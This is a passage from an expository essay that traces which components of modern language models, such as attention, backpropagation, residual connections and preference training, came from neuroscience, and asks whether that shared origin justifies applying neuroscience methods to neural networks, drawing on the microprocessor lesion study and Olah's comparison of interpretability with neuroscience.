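The term for B is the ordinary training objective. The term for A contains everything the network has learned from the old task, but it is too complicated to store. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a bell curve centred on the old weights, whose logarithm gives a quadratic penalty. The Fisher information, Fᵢ, determines the curve's width for each weight. The program estimates Fᵢ by squaring the slope of the log probability of the network's answers with respect to that weight and averaging over examples from task A. Fᵢ is high if a small change to the weight would greatly alter the answers.

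Kirkpatrick and colleagues did cite neuroscience at the time. When a mouse learns a task, some of the small, synapse-carrying bumps on its dendrites grow larger, and the enlarged bumps can persist for months while the animal learns other things. Hassabis and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers erased such changes with light and the animals forgot the task. They write that these findings, together with theories of synapses that become harder to change, inspired the algorithm. Hassabis and Kumaran helped create the algorithm, so this is a first-hand account, and Kirkpatrick's 2017 paper supports it.

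The findings suggested protecting important connections individually, and the algorithm does this. But they gave no formula for importance. The quadratic penalty and the Fisher information follow from the statistical argument, and a statistician could have derived them without knowing about dendrites. Neuroscience may have helped to choose the problem and the general kind of solution here, which is more than it did for backpropagation.

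The method does not appear to be a standard part of training for current large language models, which are all trained with backpropagation, the rule with the weakest basis in neuroscience. Researchers have tested the method on such models, but it requires storing an old value and an importance for every weight, and developers have simpler options. They can use small updates, train only a few added weights, or mix some of the earlier training text into the new material. OpenAI mixed in earlier text in 2022, after finding that training a model on people's preferences had made it worse at some other language tasks. Companies disclose little about their newest models, so some may use a related penalty.

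## Attention and the parts of a modern language model

Backpropagation adjusts a language model's weights, but engineers decide how to arrange its units. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer for translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between words, with small feedforward networks, which process each word separately.

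### How attention works

In "the dog barked", the numbers that represent "barked" start out the same no matter what barked. An attention layer adds information from the other words. It multiplies each word's activations by three tables of learned weights to get three new lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The names come from databases, where software matches a query against keys and returns the value stored under the matching key. Attention instead returns a blend of all the values, weighted by how well each one's key matches the query.

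Suppose the query for "barked" is (2, 1, 0, 1). To score each word, the layer multiplies each number in the word's key by the matching number in the query and adds up the products. For "dog", with the key (1, 1, 0, 1), the score is 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 4. The layer then divides each score by the square root of the number of entries in the key, here √4 = 2. A function called softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each result and dividing by the sum of these powers, here 11.11.

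| Word | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 0) |
| dog | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (4, 2) |
| barked | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 2) |

The output for "barked" is the weighted average of the values. Its first number is 0.09 × 1 + 0.67 × 4 + 0.24 × 0, or about 2.8, and its second is about 1.8. Most of this comes from "dog". For all the words at once, the calculation is

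Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the words' queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key.

Vaswani and colleagues divided the attention scores by √d, where d is the length of each key, to keep the network trainable. Their keys had 64 numbers. If the numbers in queries and keys vary independently with a typical size of 1, the scores typically vary by about 8. Two words whose scores differ by 8 get weights in a ratio of about 3,000 to 1. Softmax is then almost flat, so the gradients passing back through it are very small. Dividing the scores by 8 reduces the ratio to about 2.7 to 1.

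Each layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, side by side with different learned weights. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, and using only one lowered its translation score by 0.9 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. When a transformer generates text, it sets the scores of later words to minus infinity, which makes their attention weights zero. Attention ignores word order, so each word would get the same output in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each word to mark its position, though learned patterns worked almost equally well.

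"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, cites no neuroscience among its 40 references. It gives three engineering reasons for relying on attention: the amount of computation per layer, how much of it can run in parallel, and the length of the path between distant words. Recurrent networks, the usual choice at the time, read one word at a time and carry their activations forward. Information from the first word therefore takes 99 steps to reach the hundredth, whereas attention connects them in one. The larger of the paper's two transformers trained in three and a half days on eight processors and beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by more than two BLEU points.

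### The translation bottleneck

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced attention three years before the transformer appeared, to help translation networks handle long sentences. In earlier networks, an encoder compressed the source sentence into a single list of numbers, and a decoder wrote the translation from that list. The list had the same length for every sentence, so long sentences lost detail. One such network correctly translated the start of a sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients, but turned "based on his status as a health care worker" into the French for "based on his state of health".

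Bahdanau and colleagues kept a separate list of numbers for every source word. Before writing each word of the translation, the decoder computed a new weighted average of these lists. It used softmax to turn scores into weights, as the transformer does, but a small network calculated the scores. For networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the method raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8, with the greatest improvement on long sentences. Bahdanau and colleagues described it as a soft search and as a way to learn alignment, which is translation researchers' term for matching source words to translated words. They related it to a handwriting network by Alex Graves and cited no study of the brain.

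The inventors' later recollections mostly agree with the paper. In December 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published Bahdanau's account, which Turing Post reproduces in part. Bahdanau was an intern in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montreal and wanted to get around the bottleneck. His first idea, based on another of Graves's networks, was to move one cursor through the source sentence and another through the translation. This was too complicated to finish during the internship. He tried moving the cursors together, which worked but seemed inelegant to him. Then he thought of letting the decoder learn where to put the cursor. He said this was "sort of inspired" by translation exercises from his school English lessons, in which he looked back and forth between the two texts.

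In the Super Data Science Podcast's *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho* (2026), Cho recalled that Bahdanau came in one morning and sketched the idea on paper. Halfway through, Cho was sure it would work, and three or four days later they had a working version. A team at Google was training a similar translation network on eight processors, while the Montreal group had one. Cho thought a university lab had to compete with better algorithms instead of more data or hardware.

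The mechanism worked before it was named "attention", a word that now suggests a connection to the brain. Bahdanau had named the system RNNSearch, and he credits Bengio with the word. He remembered Bengio adding it to the conclusion in one of the final passes, but in the paper it appears in the description of the decoder, three times in one passage. He may have misremembered, or the text may have changed between drafts.

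### Vision models that take glimpses

A separate line of work on attention did use research on vision. *Learning to combine foveal glimpses with a third-order Boltzmann machine* (Larochelle and Hinton, 2010) started from the fact that the human retina has high resolution only near its centre, so people must move their eyes to see detail. Its artificial retina had 38 sharp pixels in the middle and 60 coarser, hexagonal regions around them, far fewer than the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit. The network combined the retina's output from several fixation points and learned where to look next.

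Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* that they took inspiration from neuroscience and cognitive science research on human eye movements. Their network extracted square patches around a chosen point, each twice as wide as the last, and resized them all to the same size. With three patches of 12 × 12, a glimpse of a 60 × 60 image contained 432 numbers instead of 3,600. After six glimpses, the network misclassified 1.86% of digits placed at random positions, against 2.31% for a small convolutional network. The choice of where to look is not differentiable, so they used reinforcement learning to train that part.

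These designs depend on the finding that the retina's resolution is not uniform, which gave both groups a reason to blur the edges of a glimpse. The approach survives in a small field called active vision, where *FoAViS* (2026) credits Mnih and colleagues with the full set of components that newer models still use. Language models do not descend from this approach. Bahdanau and colleagues published three months after Mnih and colleagues and cited neither glimpse paper.

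Xu, Ba and colleagues, including Cho and Bengio, brought the two lines of work together in *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015), which applied attention to writing captions for images. They compared "hard" attention, which picks one location at a time as in the glimpse models, with the "soft" weighted average from translation. In the introduction, they call attention one of the most curious facets of the human visual system and cite reviews of it. The translation group had already been using soft attention for months, but a reader who started with this paper could easily conclude that it came from the study of vision.

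### The case for an indirect debt

Zador and colleagues write that attention in transformers draws on "the cortical principle that processing resources must be allocated selectively to relevant inputts". The best evidence for some influence of this kind is Bengio's statement to Turing Post that his group knew of Larochelle and Hinton's paper, and of much earlier work on attention in cognitive science and neuroscience. Hugo Larochelle had been Bengio's doctoral student. Research on eye movements could therefore have reached the laboratory that invented soft attention, and Bengio may have taken more than the name from it.

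But Bengio said his own insight became strong while he was working on translation. The old networks worked like someone who reads a whole French book and then writes it out in English from memory, whereas a human translator keeps looking back at a few words at a time. This observation and Bahdanau's memory of his own gaze are both about behaviour, so they belong to everyday psychology. Bahdanau also said the mechanism emerged independently of earlier cognitive science papers and was probably inevitable. Turing Post still concludes that work in cognitive science and neuroscience inspired it, which goes further than either man's account.

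Hassabis and colleagues instead describe attention in the translation network as a spotlight directed at the contents of memory. They link it to retrieving memories by content, an idea they say John Hopfield brought to AI from neuroscience in 1982. Matching a query against keys is retrieval by content, and in 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that attention is mathematically equivalent to one step of retrieval in a modernised Hopfield network. But this was six years after Bahdanau's invention, and Bahdanau and colleagues did not cite Hopfield. Jürgen Schmidhuber points to another precedent, a network he described in the early 1990s that closely resembles a simplified form of attention. According to Turing Post, that network did not influence Bahdanau either.

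The principle that Zador and colleagues cite also describes transformers poorly. A glimpse model processes only a small part of the image, so its computation need not grow with the image's size. Standard attention scores every word against every other. A text of 1,000 words needs about a million scores in each head, or half that if the model scores each word only against earlier ones, and doubling the text quadruples the number. Bahdanau and colleagues listed the need to score every source word as a drawback. The weights are selective, in that irrelevant words contribute little to the average, but the network must compute scores for those words first.

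In a podcast from The Transmitter (2025), the neuroscientist Dean Buonomano doubts that attention in transformers deserves its name. He argues that it measures how strongly pairs of words are related, while attention in animals adjusts processing according to expectations or the animal's own choice. He also finds the arithmetic awkward for neurons, because most layers multiply activations by fixed weights, which could stand for synapses, but attention multiplies one set of activations by another. Transformers also have no internal sense of time, so ChatGPT cannot wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada without an external tool.

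These objections are about resemblance, and a method can come from the brain without resembling it closely. The objection about arithmetic is also weaker than the others, because neuroscientists have described cells in which one signal, such as gaze direction, multiplies the response to another. Larochelle and Hinton used a similar multiplication to combine what their network saw with where it was looking. But Buonomano's comparison does remove one argument that Zador and colleagues could have made. If the inventors' records show no cortical source, a close match to cortical attention might still have suggested that there was one. Buonomano does not find a close match.

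### Word vectors and next-word prediction

A language model learns the list of numbers, or vector, that represents each token. In 2003 Bengio and colleagues used such vectors because training text can't cover most word sequences. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten words, so nearly every long sequence in new text is absent from the training data. If "cat" and "dog" have similar vectors, a network trained on "the cat is walking on the sidewalk" will also give a reasonable probability to the same sentence about a dog.

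Gundersen, in *A History of Large Language Models*, traces the idea of spreading a word's meaning over many numbers back to McCulloch and Pitts. But in their networks the firing of one neuron stood for one statement, which is close to the opposite. A nearer source is Hinton's 1986 work on learning family relationships, which was part of the psychological modelling done by Rumelhart's group. Hassabis and colleagues also credit that group with early models that represented sentences as vectors. The group's work drew on the older idea of distributed memory, which Rosenblatt had taken from Lashley's experiments on brain damage.

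Predicting the next word has a mathematical origin. In 1913 Andrey Markov analysed how vowels and consonants follow one another in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. In 1948 Claude Shannon generated imitation English by choosing each word according to how often it followed the previous one, and in 1951 he had people guess the next letter of a text to measure how predictable English is. Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist, trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in 1990. Its hidden activations separated nouns from verbs, and animate nouns from inanimate ones, although nobody had labelled the words. Elman wanted to know how a mind could learn structure that unfolds over time, so psychology helped to show what a network could learn from prediction. Bengio and colleagues then combined prediction with learned word vectors. Gundersen points out that the largest models still train on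 the same basic task.

### Parts that keep deep networks trainable

Several components exist because error signals shrink or grow as they pass through many steps. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced long short-term memory, a recurrent network with memory cells that pass their contents forward at full strength. Learned gates, numbers between 0 and 1, control what enters and leaves each cell. Bahdanau and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their gated units, which provide paths along which the product of slopes stays close to 1.

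Hassabis and colleagues see close parallels between the memory cells in LSTM networks and earlier networks inspired by neuroscience. The term "memory" makes the comparison seem natural, but Hochreiter found the problem the cells were designed to solve, vanishing gradients, by analysing the mathematics of training. Buonomano lists the cells' gates among the operations that are easy for a digital computer but less realistic for neural circuits. Transformers dropped memory cells, although some recent models combine attention with gated recurrent layers.

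Residual connections deal with the same difficulty across layers. Kaiming He and colleagues reported in 2015 that a 56-layer image network fitted even its training examples worse than a 20-layer one. They let each block of layers compute only a change to its input:

output = x + F(x)

If F contributes nothing useful, the block can pass x on unchanged, and error signals can travel back along the direct path. In 2016, after this design was introduced, Qianli Liao and Tomaso Poggio noted its similarity to recurrent processing in the visual cortex.

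Layer normalisation keeps activations in a steady range by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread. Activations of 1, 2 and 3 become about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Jimmy Ba, Jamie Kiros and Hinton proposed the method in 2016 because batch normalisation needs large batches of examples and is hard to apply to recurrent networks. Neurons in the visual cortex also seem to divide their responses by the activity of their neighbours, and Mengye Ren and colleagues connected this to layer normalisation soon afterwards. Many current models use a version that leaves out the subtraction.

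The feedforward networks in the original transformer used rectified units. Many newer models use gated activation functions, which multiply one weighted sum by a nonlinear function of another. Yann Dauphin and colleagues developed gated units for language in 2016, partly to help error signals travel back through the network. Noam Shazeer tested several versions in transformers in 2020. He offered no explanation for their success and attributed it to "divine benevolence".

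### Experts, optimisers and human preferences

A mixture of experts replaces one large feedforward network with many smaller ones and sends each token to only a few of them. A model with 64 experts might use two for each token, so it can store far more weights than it computes with at any moment. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Hinton introduced the approach in 1991 to stop different parts of a task from interfering with one another. That year Jacobs, Jordan and Barto also tested a related network on identifying and locating objects, tasks that many neuroscientists assign to separate pathways in the brain. Shazeer and colleagues published a version for large language networks in 2017 to add weights without adding much computation. A mixture of experts comes closer than attention to allocating resources selectively, but its inventors' main reasons were computational.

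The transformer's optimiser, Adam, turns slopes into changes of weight. Diederik Kingma and Ba introduced it in 2014. For each weight it keeps a running average of the slope, m, and of the squared slope, v, and changes the weight by roughly

−η · m / √v

A weight whose slope is always 100 and one whose slope is always 0.01 therefore move by the same amount, η. The method came from statistics and numerical optimisation. Some developers have since adopted other optimisers for part of the network, also for mathematical reasons.

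For training on human preferences, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score such that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

With scores of 2 and 1, the probability is about 0.73. This formula comes from the statistics of paired comparisons, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone helped found in 1927 by studying how people judge stimuli. Paul Christiano and colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning in 2017 and taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. For a language model, reinforcement learning adjusts the model to produce answers with higher scores. One common method uses temporal-difference errors, while some newer ones compare several answers to the same question without estimating future reward.

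### A tally of influences

The table below classifies each technique by the main influence on its design. "None found" means the record contains only engineering or mathematical reasons for the design, even if someone later noticed a similarity to the brain. The last column is based on language models whose designs are public.

| Technique | Main influence from the study of brains or minds | In current language models? |
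|---|---|---|
| Unit that sums inputs and fires at a threshold | Specific finding | In part: the sum, without all-or-nothing firing |
| Memory spread over many connections | Specific finding | Yes |
| Local detectors, pooling and hierarchy in image networks | Specific finding | No |
| Response normalisation | Specific finding | No |
| Glimpses in vision models | Specific finding | No |
| Rectified unit | Loose inspiration | In part: often replaced by gated functions |
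| Dropout | Loose inspiration | Rarely |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Loose inspiration | No |
| Temporal-difference learning | Psychology | In part: some reward training |
| Word vectors | Psychology | Yes |
| Training on human preferences | Psychology | Yes |
| Exact weight sharing | None found | Yes |
| Max pooling | None found | No |
| Backpropagation | None found | Yes |
| Experience replay | None found | Rarely |
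| Next-word prediction | None found | Yes |
| Attention | None found | Yes |
| Gated memory cells | None found | In part: some mixed designs |
| Residual connections | None found | Yes |
| Layer normalisation | None found | Yes |
| Gated activation functions | None found | Yes |
| Mixture of experts | None found | Yes, in many large models |
| Adam and related optimisers | None found | Yes |

Of the 23 techniques, 12 are in current models without a major qualification. Nine of those were designed with no known influence from neuroscience or psychology, two come mainly from psychology, and one, distributed memory, comes from a neuroscience finding. Neuroscience contributed most to image networks, and language models have dropped most of what it contributed. For example, convolution's local detectors came from Hubel and Wiesel, but transformers kept only its exact weight sharing, applying the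 same weights to the word at every position.

Zador and colleagues' claim that specific neuroscience findings produced each major advance is therefore right about the artificial neuron and the convolutional network, but wrong about attention and temporal-difference learning. They acknowledge that Sutton and Barto formalised the temporal-difference signal independently of Schultz's discovery. They also write that architectural ideas such as the transformer originated in academic research and that industry only scaled them up. The transformer came from Google, although the attention mechanism inside it came from a university.

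Counting the rows in the table treats every component as equally important, which understates the oldest contributions. Quanta Magazine credits McCulloch and Pitts with the groundwork for many of today's most powerful systems, and every later component in the table operates on networks of weighted sums. A transformer could not exist without those sums, whereas removing layer normalisation would make it harder to train. The table also omits Hinton's view that the example of the brain kept researchers working on neural networks at all.

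Some of the classifications are also debatable. Attention could move to psychology because of Bahdanau's school exercises and Bengio's remarks about human translators. The rectified unit could count as a specific finding, since Fukushima wanted outputs that behaved like firing rates. Mixture of experts could count as loose inspiration. Someone who defines neuroscience as broadly as Hassabis and colleagues do would credit it with three of the 12 surviving techniques, or four if attention is included. Dividing the rows differently, for example by treating word vectors as a case of distributed memory, would also change the totals.

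## Whether a shared origin is a reason to expect transfer

The history of deep learning is sometimes taken as a reason to think that neuroscience can explain trained networks. Written out, the argument is:

1. Deep learning derives from neuroscience.
2. What it took from neuroscience still governs how trained networks work.
3. Therefore, whatever explains brains will also explain networks.

### Testing the premises

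Deep learning derives only partly from neuroscience. The artificial neuron and the layout of image networks came from findings about nervous systems, but backpropagation and attention did not. Most parts of a current language model have no known source in neuroscience.

Even if every part of a neural network came from neuroscience, engineers could have copied only what neuroscientists already knew, or thought they knew. The inherited parts are therefore the ones that least need explaining. For example, engineers already know that a unit computes a weighted sum.

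The inherited parts also don't determine most of what a trained network does. Whether a McCulloch–Pitts neuron computes "A and B" or "A or B" depends on its wiring, and one transformer can translate French while another with the same architecture plays chess, because training gave them different weights. The inherited idea of distributed memory matters more, because it suggests that damage to a few units will often do little harm, which affects which experiments are worth running.

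The argument also assumes that neuroscience explains brains. Zador, who holds that AI's major advances came from neuroscience, doubted this in a 2016 Science News article, *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. He said that researchers can assign functions to brain areas, but "we don't actually understand how the brain computes". Even if brains and networks share an origin, neuroscientists cannot apply to networks an explanation they do not yet have for brains.

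### Homology and analogy

Biologists distinguish two reasons why parts of different species may be alike. Homologous parts, such as the bones in a bat's wing and a whale's flipper, come from the same part in a common ancestor, whatever they do now. Analogous parts, such as the wings of a bat and a dragonfly, do the same job but evolved separately. Someone who wanted to know how a bat stays in the air would learn more from the dragonfly than from the whale, because lift depends on the wing's present shape and movement.

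Homologous parts can change their function completely. Mammals have two more bones in the middle ear than reptiles and birds do. *Q&A: Morphological insights into evolution* traces both to the jaw joint of mammals' reptile-like ancestors. When those animals evolved a second jaw joint, the old one became less important. *Morganucodon*, a fossil relative of mammals, used both joints. The bones of the old joint later shrank, separated from the jaw and came to be used for hearing. Studying a lizard's jaw can therefore show where these bones came from, but not how they carry sound.

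Ancestry is useful evidence in biology. Researchers test drugs on mice partly because mice and humans inherited thousands of genes from a common ancestor, so the two species are probably alike in many ways that nobody has checked. This works because inheritance copies nearly everything, including what nobody has noticed, and much of it changes slowly. In deep learning, however, engineers copied only a few features they had chosen from the brain, then replaced many of them within decades. Researchers can also inspect a network directly, so they have less need to guess how it works from its ancestry.

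### A computer design based on a theory of neurons

The digital computer is a useful test of the argument because an influential early design drew on the same theory as the artificial neuron. John von Neumann's *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (1945) described a machine with separate parts for arithmetic, control, memory, input and output. The report's only citation is to McCulloch and Pitts, as Communications of the ACM notes.

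Von Neumann compared the arithmetic, control and memory parts of a computer to the associative neurons of the human nervous system, and the input and output to sensory and motor neurons. He needed components with distinct states, and he observed that the neurons of higher animals qualify because they are either quiet or excited. Following McCulloch and Pitts, he ignored complications such as changes in a neuron's threshold after it has been active. He wrote that telegraph relays or vacuum tubes could imitate this simplified neuron.

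He also had engineering reasons for his choices. Vacuum tubes could react in about a microsecond, roughly a thousand times faster than a synapse and ten thousand times faster than an ordinary relay. A tube that either passes current or blocks it suits binary digits, which also simplify multiplication. So much of the machine would probably have been the same even if research on neurons had found something different. But on citations alone, the computer has a better claim to descend from neuroscience than the transformer, whose inventors cited no neuroscience. If a shared origin were enough for methods to transfer, the methods of neuroscience should work well on computers.

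### The microprocessor study

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscience methods on a computer chip. They were testing the methods themselves, not whether a shared origin is a reason to expect them to transfer. Neuroscientists cannot check their explanations of the brain against a known answer, so they chose a system that engineers understand completely.

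The chip was the MOS 6502, which was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Another team had removed the chip's packaging with hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out the wiring of 3,510 transistors. Their simulation was accurate enough to run commercial games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each without a player, because the simulator was too slow for anyone to play.

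A good analysis would have led towards the description that engineering students learn. The chip reads an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch on the circuits needed to carry it out. These circuits move or combine numbers held in small stores called registers. The chip adds numbers with an arithmetic unit containing one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

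The wiring alone revealed little of this. An algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their connections had already been applied to a region containing three registers. The groups it found included transistors that store a value and others that mostly invert a signal. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not show how the chip carries out instructions.

In the lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors each affected two games, and 186 affected only one. The transistors perform general functions such as addition, and some games presumably did not need a particular function before their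 first frame, so these results don't show that the chip contains transistors specific to *Donkey Kong*.

Neuroscientists also plot how a cell's firing changes with a property of a stimulus, such as the angle of a bar. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a pulse, and plotted the rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness. But none of the five transistors they show was directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness, and their responses probably reflected differences between stages of the game.

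In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs showed almost no correlation, yet a model that treated the transistors as independent badly mispredicted how many would switch together. Recordings from neurons show the same combination, and neuroscientists often take it as a clue to how the cells interact, but the chip produced it with very simple interactions.

Jonas and Kording then averaged activity over patches of the chip, as some electrodes and brain scanners do with groups of neurons. They found rhythms that differed between regions and looked much like a brain's. On the chip, these rhythms are by-products of the computation.

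*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* uses Granger causality to look for influences between regions of the chip. Region X counts as influencing region Y if X's past activity improves predictions of Y beyond what Y's own past allows. The analysis correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, a register that holds results, and that the decoder affects the chip's status bits. But it missed the accumulator's effect on the other registers in *Pitfall*, and in *Donkey Kong* it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently.

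The last analysis condensed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns over time. Two of them followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are real, but Jonas and Kording recognised them by comparing the patterns with a list of 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and a neuroscientist recording from a brain has no such list.

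Several methods found something true about the chip, but together they did not reveal how it processes information. More data would not have solved this, since Jonas and Kording could already record every transistor. They thought better theories would help, along with experiments that isolate one computation. Someone who suspected that the chip contained adders, for example, could have looked for them.

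The result weakens the argument from origin whether or not the methods work on brains. If they do work on brains, they still fell short on a machine whose design drew on a theory of neurons, so a shared origin was not enough for them to transfer. If they do not, as Jonas and Kording feared, neuroscience has less to offer the study of networks.

### Why a trained network is different

According to Science News, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison between chips and brains "provocative, but misleading". Brains vary in their responses and have spare circuits that can take over when others fail. Evolution shaped them over millions of years, whereas a small team designed the 6502 chip. Sejnowski also pointed out that a computer's software is separate from its hardware, while in the brain "the software is the hardware".

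This last difference matters for the lesion experiment. Training changes a network's weights to suit its task, but the games were programs stored outside the processor, and all three used the same adder. Nobody had changed the processor's transistors to suit *Donkey Kong*, so disabling them was a poor way to learn about the game.

A neuroscientist develops this objection in *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*. Engineers build computers in levels that can be designed separately, so someone designing transistors doesn't need to think about games. Nobody can redesign a brain or a trained network one level at a time. Learning gradually adjusts many parts according to how well the whole system performs. The neuroscientist guesses that this creates closer links between the parts and the outside world. That would explain why researchers have found human brain cells that respond to one famous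 person, and far more interpretable patterns in language models than Jonas and Kording found in the chip.

Jonas and Kording agreed that people should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains. But they noted that brains also contain parts that change their function, and that the brain is only approximately divided into specialised areas. They saw little reason to think the same methods would be more meaningful on brains than on processors.

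The objection is convincing for a network trained on one task. Language models are a harder case because the same weights translate, do arithmetic and write programs. The prompt determines which task the model does, somewhat as a program determines what a chip does. A researcher could therefore still make the *Donkey Kong* mistake of concluding that a unit is specialised for one test when it does something general that only this test required.

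The objection does not support the argument from origin either. If gradual learning makes networks suitable for these methods, that suitability depends on backpropagation, which did not come from neuroscience.

### Reasons that do not depend on history

Some of the other reasons for applying neuroscience to networks support borrowing its methods, such as lesion experiments, while others support borrowing its findings, such as the discovery that damage to the hippocampus impairs the formation of new memories. A finding carries over only if the brain and the network are alike in the relevant way, but a method can be useful even if they work differently, because it may reveal the difference.

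In both brains and networks, parts acquire their roles through learning, and many parts work on the same information at once. These similarities are a reason to borrow methods. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that a method requires only that the data fit its assumptions. For example, if two species perform the same task, a good method should work on both and may reveal that they solve it differently. Lindsay considers networks better than a microprocessor for testing neuroscience's tools, partly because their units sum weighted inputs and work in parallel, as neurons do. The weighted sum came from neuroscience, but it matters here only because networks still use it.

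At a workshop covered by The Transmitter, Lindsay proposed merging neuroscience with related fields under the name "neural systems understanding" because their goals and methods are now so similar. Lindsay thought neuroscience would benefit most. Some of the methods already match. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the probes that researchers train on a network's activations are essentially equivalent to a method for reading patterns in brain scans.

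Methods may still need adapting. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) applies measures from neuroscience to language models, but notes that a model provides only one sample of activations per token. Scalp electrodes record 250 to 1,000 samples per second, so a 300-token text yields as many samples as about a second or less of brain recording. Neuroscientists typically record for minutes or hours.

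Even without a shared origin, findings about brains could apply to networks because both perform some of the same tasks. Biologists call similarity that arises this way analogy. 80,000 Hours, introducing a podcast interview with Olah, suggests that evolution and gradient descent (the repeated adjustment of weights to reduce error) often reach similar solutions to similar problems.

How often this happens should depend on how many good solutions exist. A network that tells all-black images from all-white ones could rely on any single pixel, so two such networks may have nothing in common. Far fewer designs can recognise a thousand kinds of object from any angle and in any light. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins use the term "contravariance principle" for the idea that harder tasks leave less room for variation. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) applies the principle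 to minimal solutions of hard tasks.

*The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) argues more generally that any system that persists must predict its surroundings, which requires it to compress information. Limited resources then favour representations that remain useful when conditions change. But the paper adds that these representations need not match the real causes of events unless further conditions hold. Two systems could therefore both predict well while relying on different regularities.

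Similar tasks are a reason to expect a finding about the brain to hold in a network, but only to the extent that the tasks match. Image networks and the visual cortex both have to recognise objects despite changes in position and lighting. A language model does not have to find food or keep a body at the right temperature, so task similarity gives little reason to expect findings about hunger to apply to it. Even when the tasks match closely, a finding about the brain is a hypothesis to test in each network.

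Language models also learn from human writing. Anthropic explains that predicting text accurately involves producing realistic conversations between people and stories whose characters have believable psychology. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that models first learn to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one, the Assistant. It therefore recommends reasoning about the Assistant's psychology much as one would a person's.

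This is a reason to borrow findings from psychology more than from neuroscience. Text records what people say and do, but very little about which of their neurons were firing. Anthropic notes, for example, that a model needs some grasp of emotion to predict text, since an angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one. The model could acquire this grasp with internal mechanisms quite unlike a person's. Anthropic's researchers did find patterns of activation for emotions. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, these patterns mostly concern the emotion relevant at one point in the text. The researchers found no lasting activity corresponding to an emotional state of the Assistant.

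### Olah's comparison of the two fields

Five years before his talk at COSYNE, Olah listed reasons why his job was easier than a neuroscientist's. Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) admits to knowing little about actual neuroscience, and describes six advantages of studying artificial networks:

- Researchers can record every unit's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and return to exactly the same units later.
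- They know every connection and its weight. A wiring diagram of a brain would not show how strong the connections are, or whether they excite or inhibit.
- Shared weights greatly reduce the number of different units. The first visual area of the human cortex has about 150 million neurons, while Olah counted only about 1,000 distinct units in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image network.
- Researchers can start from random noise and adjust an image until it strongly activates a unit. If a complete dog's head appears, the unit probably detects the whole head and not just an ear or some fur.
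- They can switch off units, set them to chosen values or edit single weights. In one experiment, researchers made a game-playing program blind to one kind of enemy without harming its other skills.
- Different laboratories can study the same network. Olah and his colleagues all knew one unit of InceptionV1 as a car detector, whereas neuroscientists soon lose access to any particular neuron.

Olah mentioned as a bonus that the work doesn't require animal experiments, though he thought people should consider whether networks might themselves deserve moral concern at some point.

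None of these advantages depends on a common origin, and most exist because networks differ from brains. The small number of distinct units, for example, comes from exact weight sharing, which the visual cortex lacks. Some of the advantages are also weaker for current language models. Transformers share weights across positions in a text but still have far too many units to study one by one. Outside researchers can inspect all the weights only when a developer publishes them.

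The usual reply to Olah is that complete access to a network does not by itself produce an understanding of it. Buonomano wrote in The Transmitter that every connection and weight in ChatGPT is known, yet this has not produced any "immediate or deep understanding of how it works". Jonas and Kording had equally complete access to their chip. Lindsay concludes from such cases that better recordings would not solve all of neuroscience's problems, because its methods of analysis may be inadequate too. A neuroscientist who cannot explain a result can blame signals from an unrecorded part of the brain, but someone studying an artificial network cannot, because all of it can be recorded.

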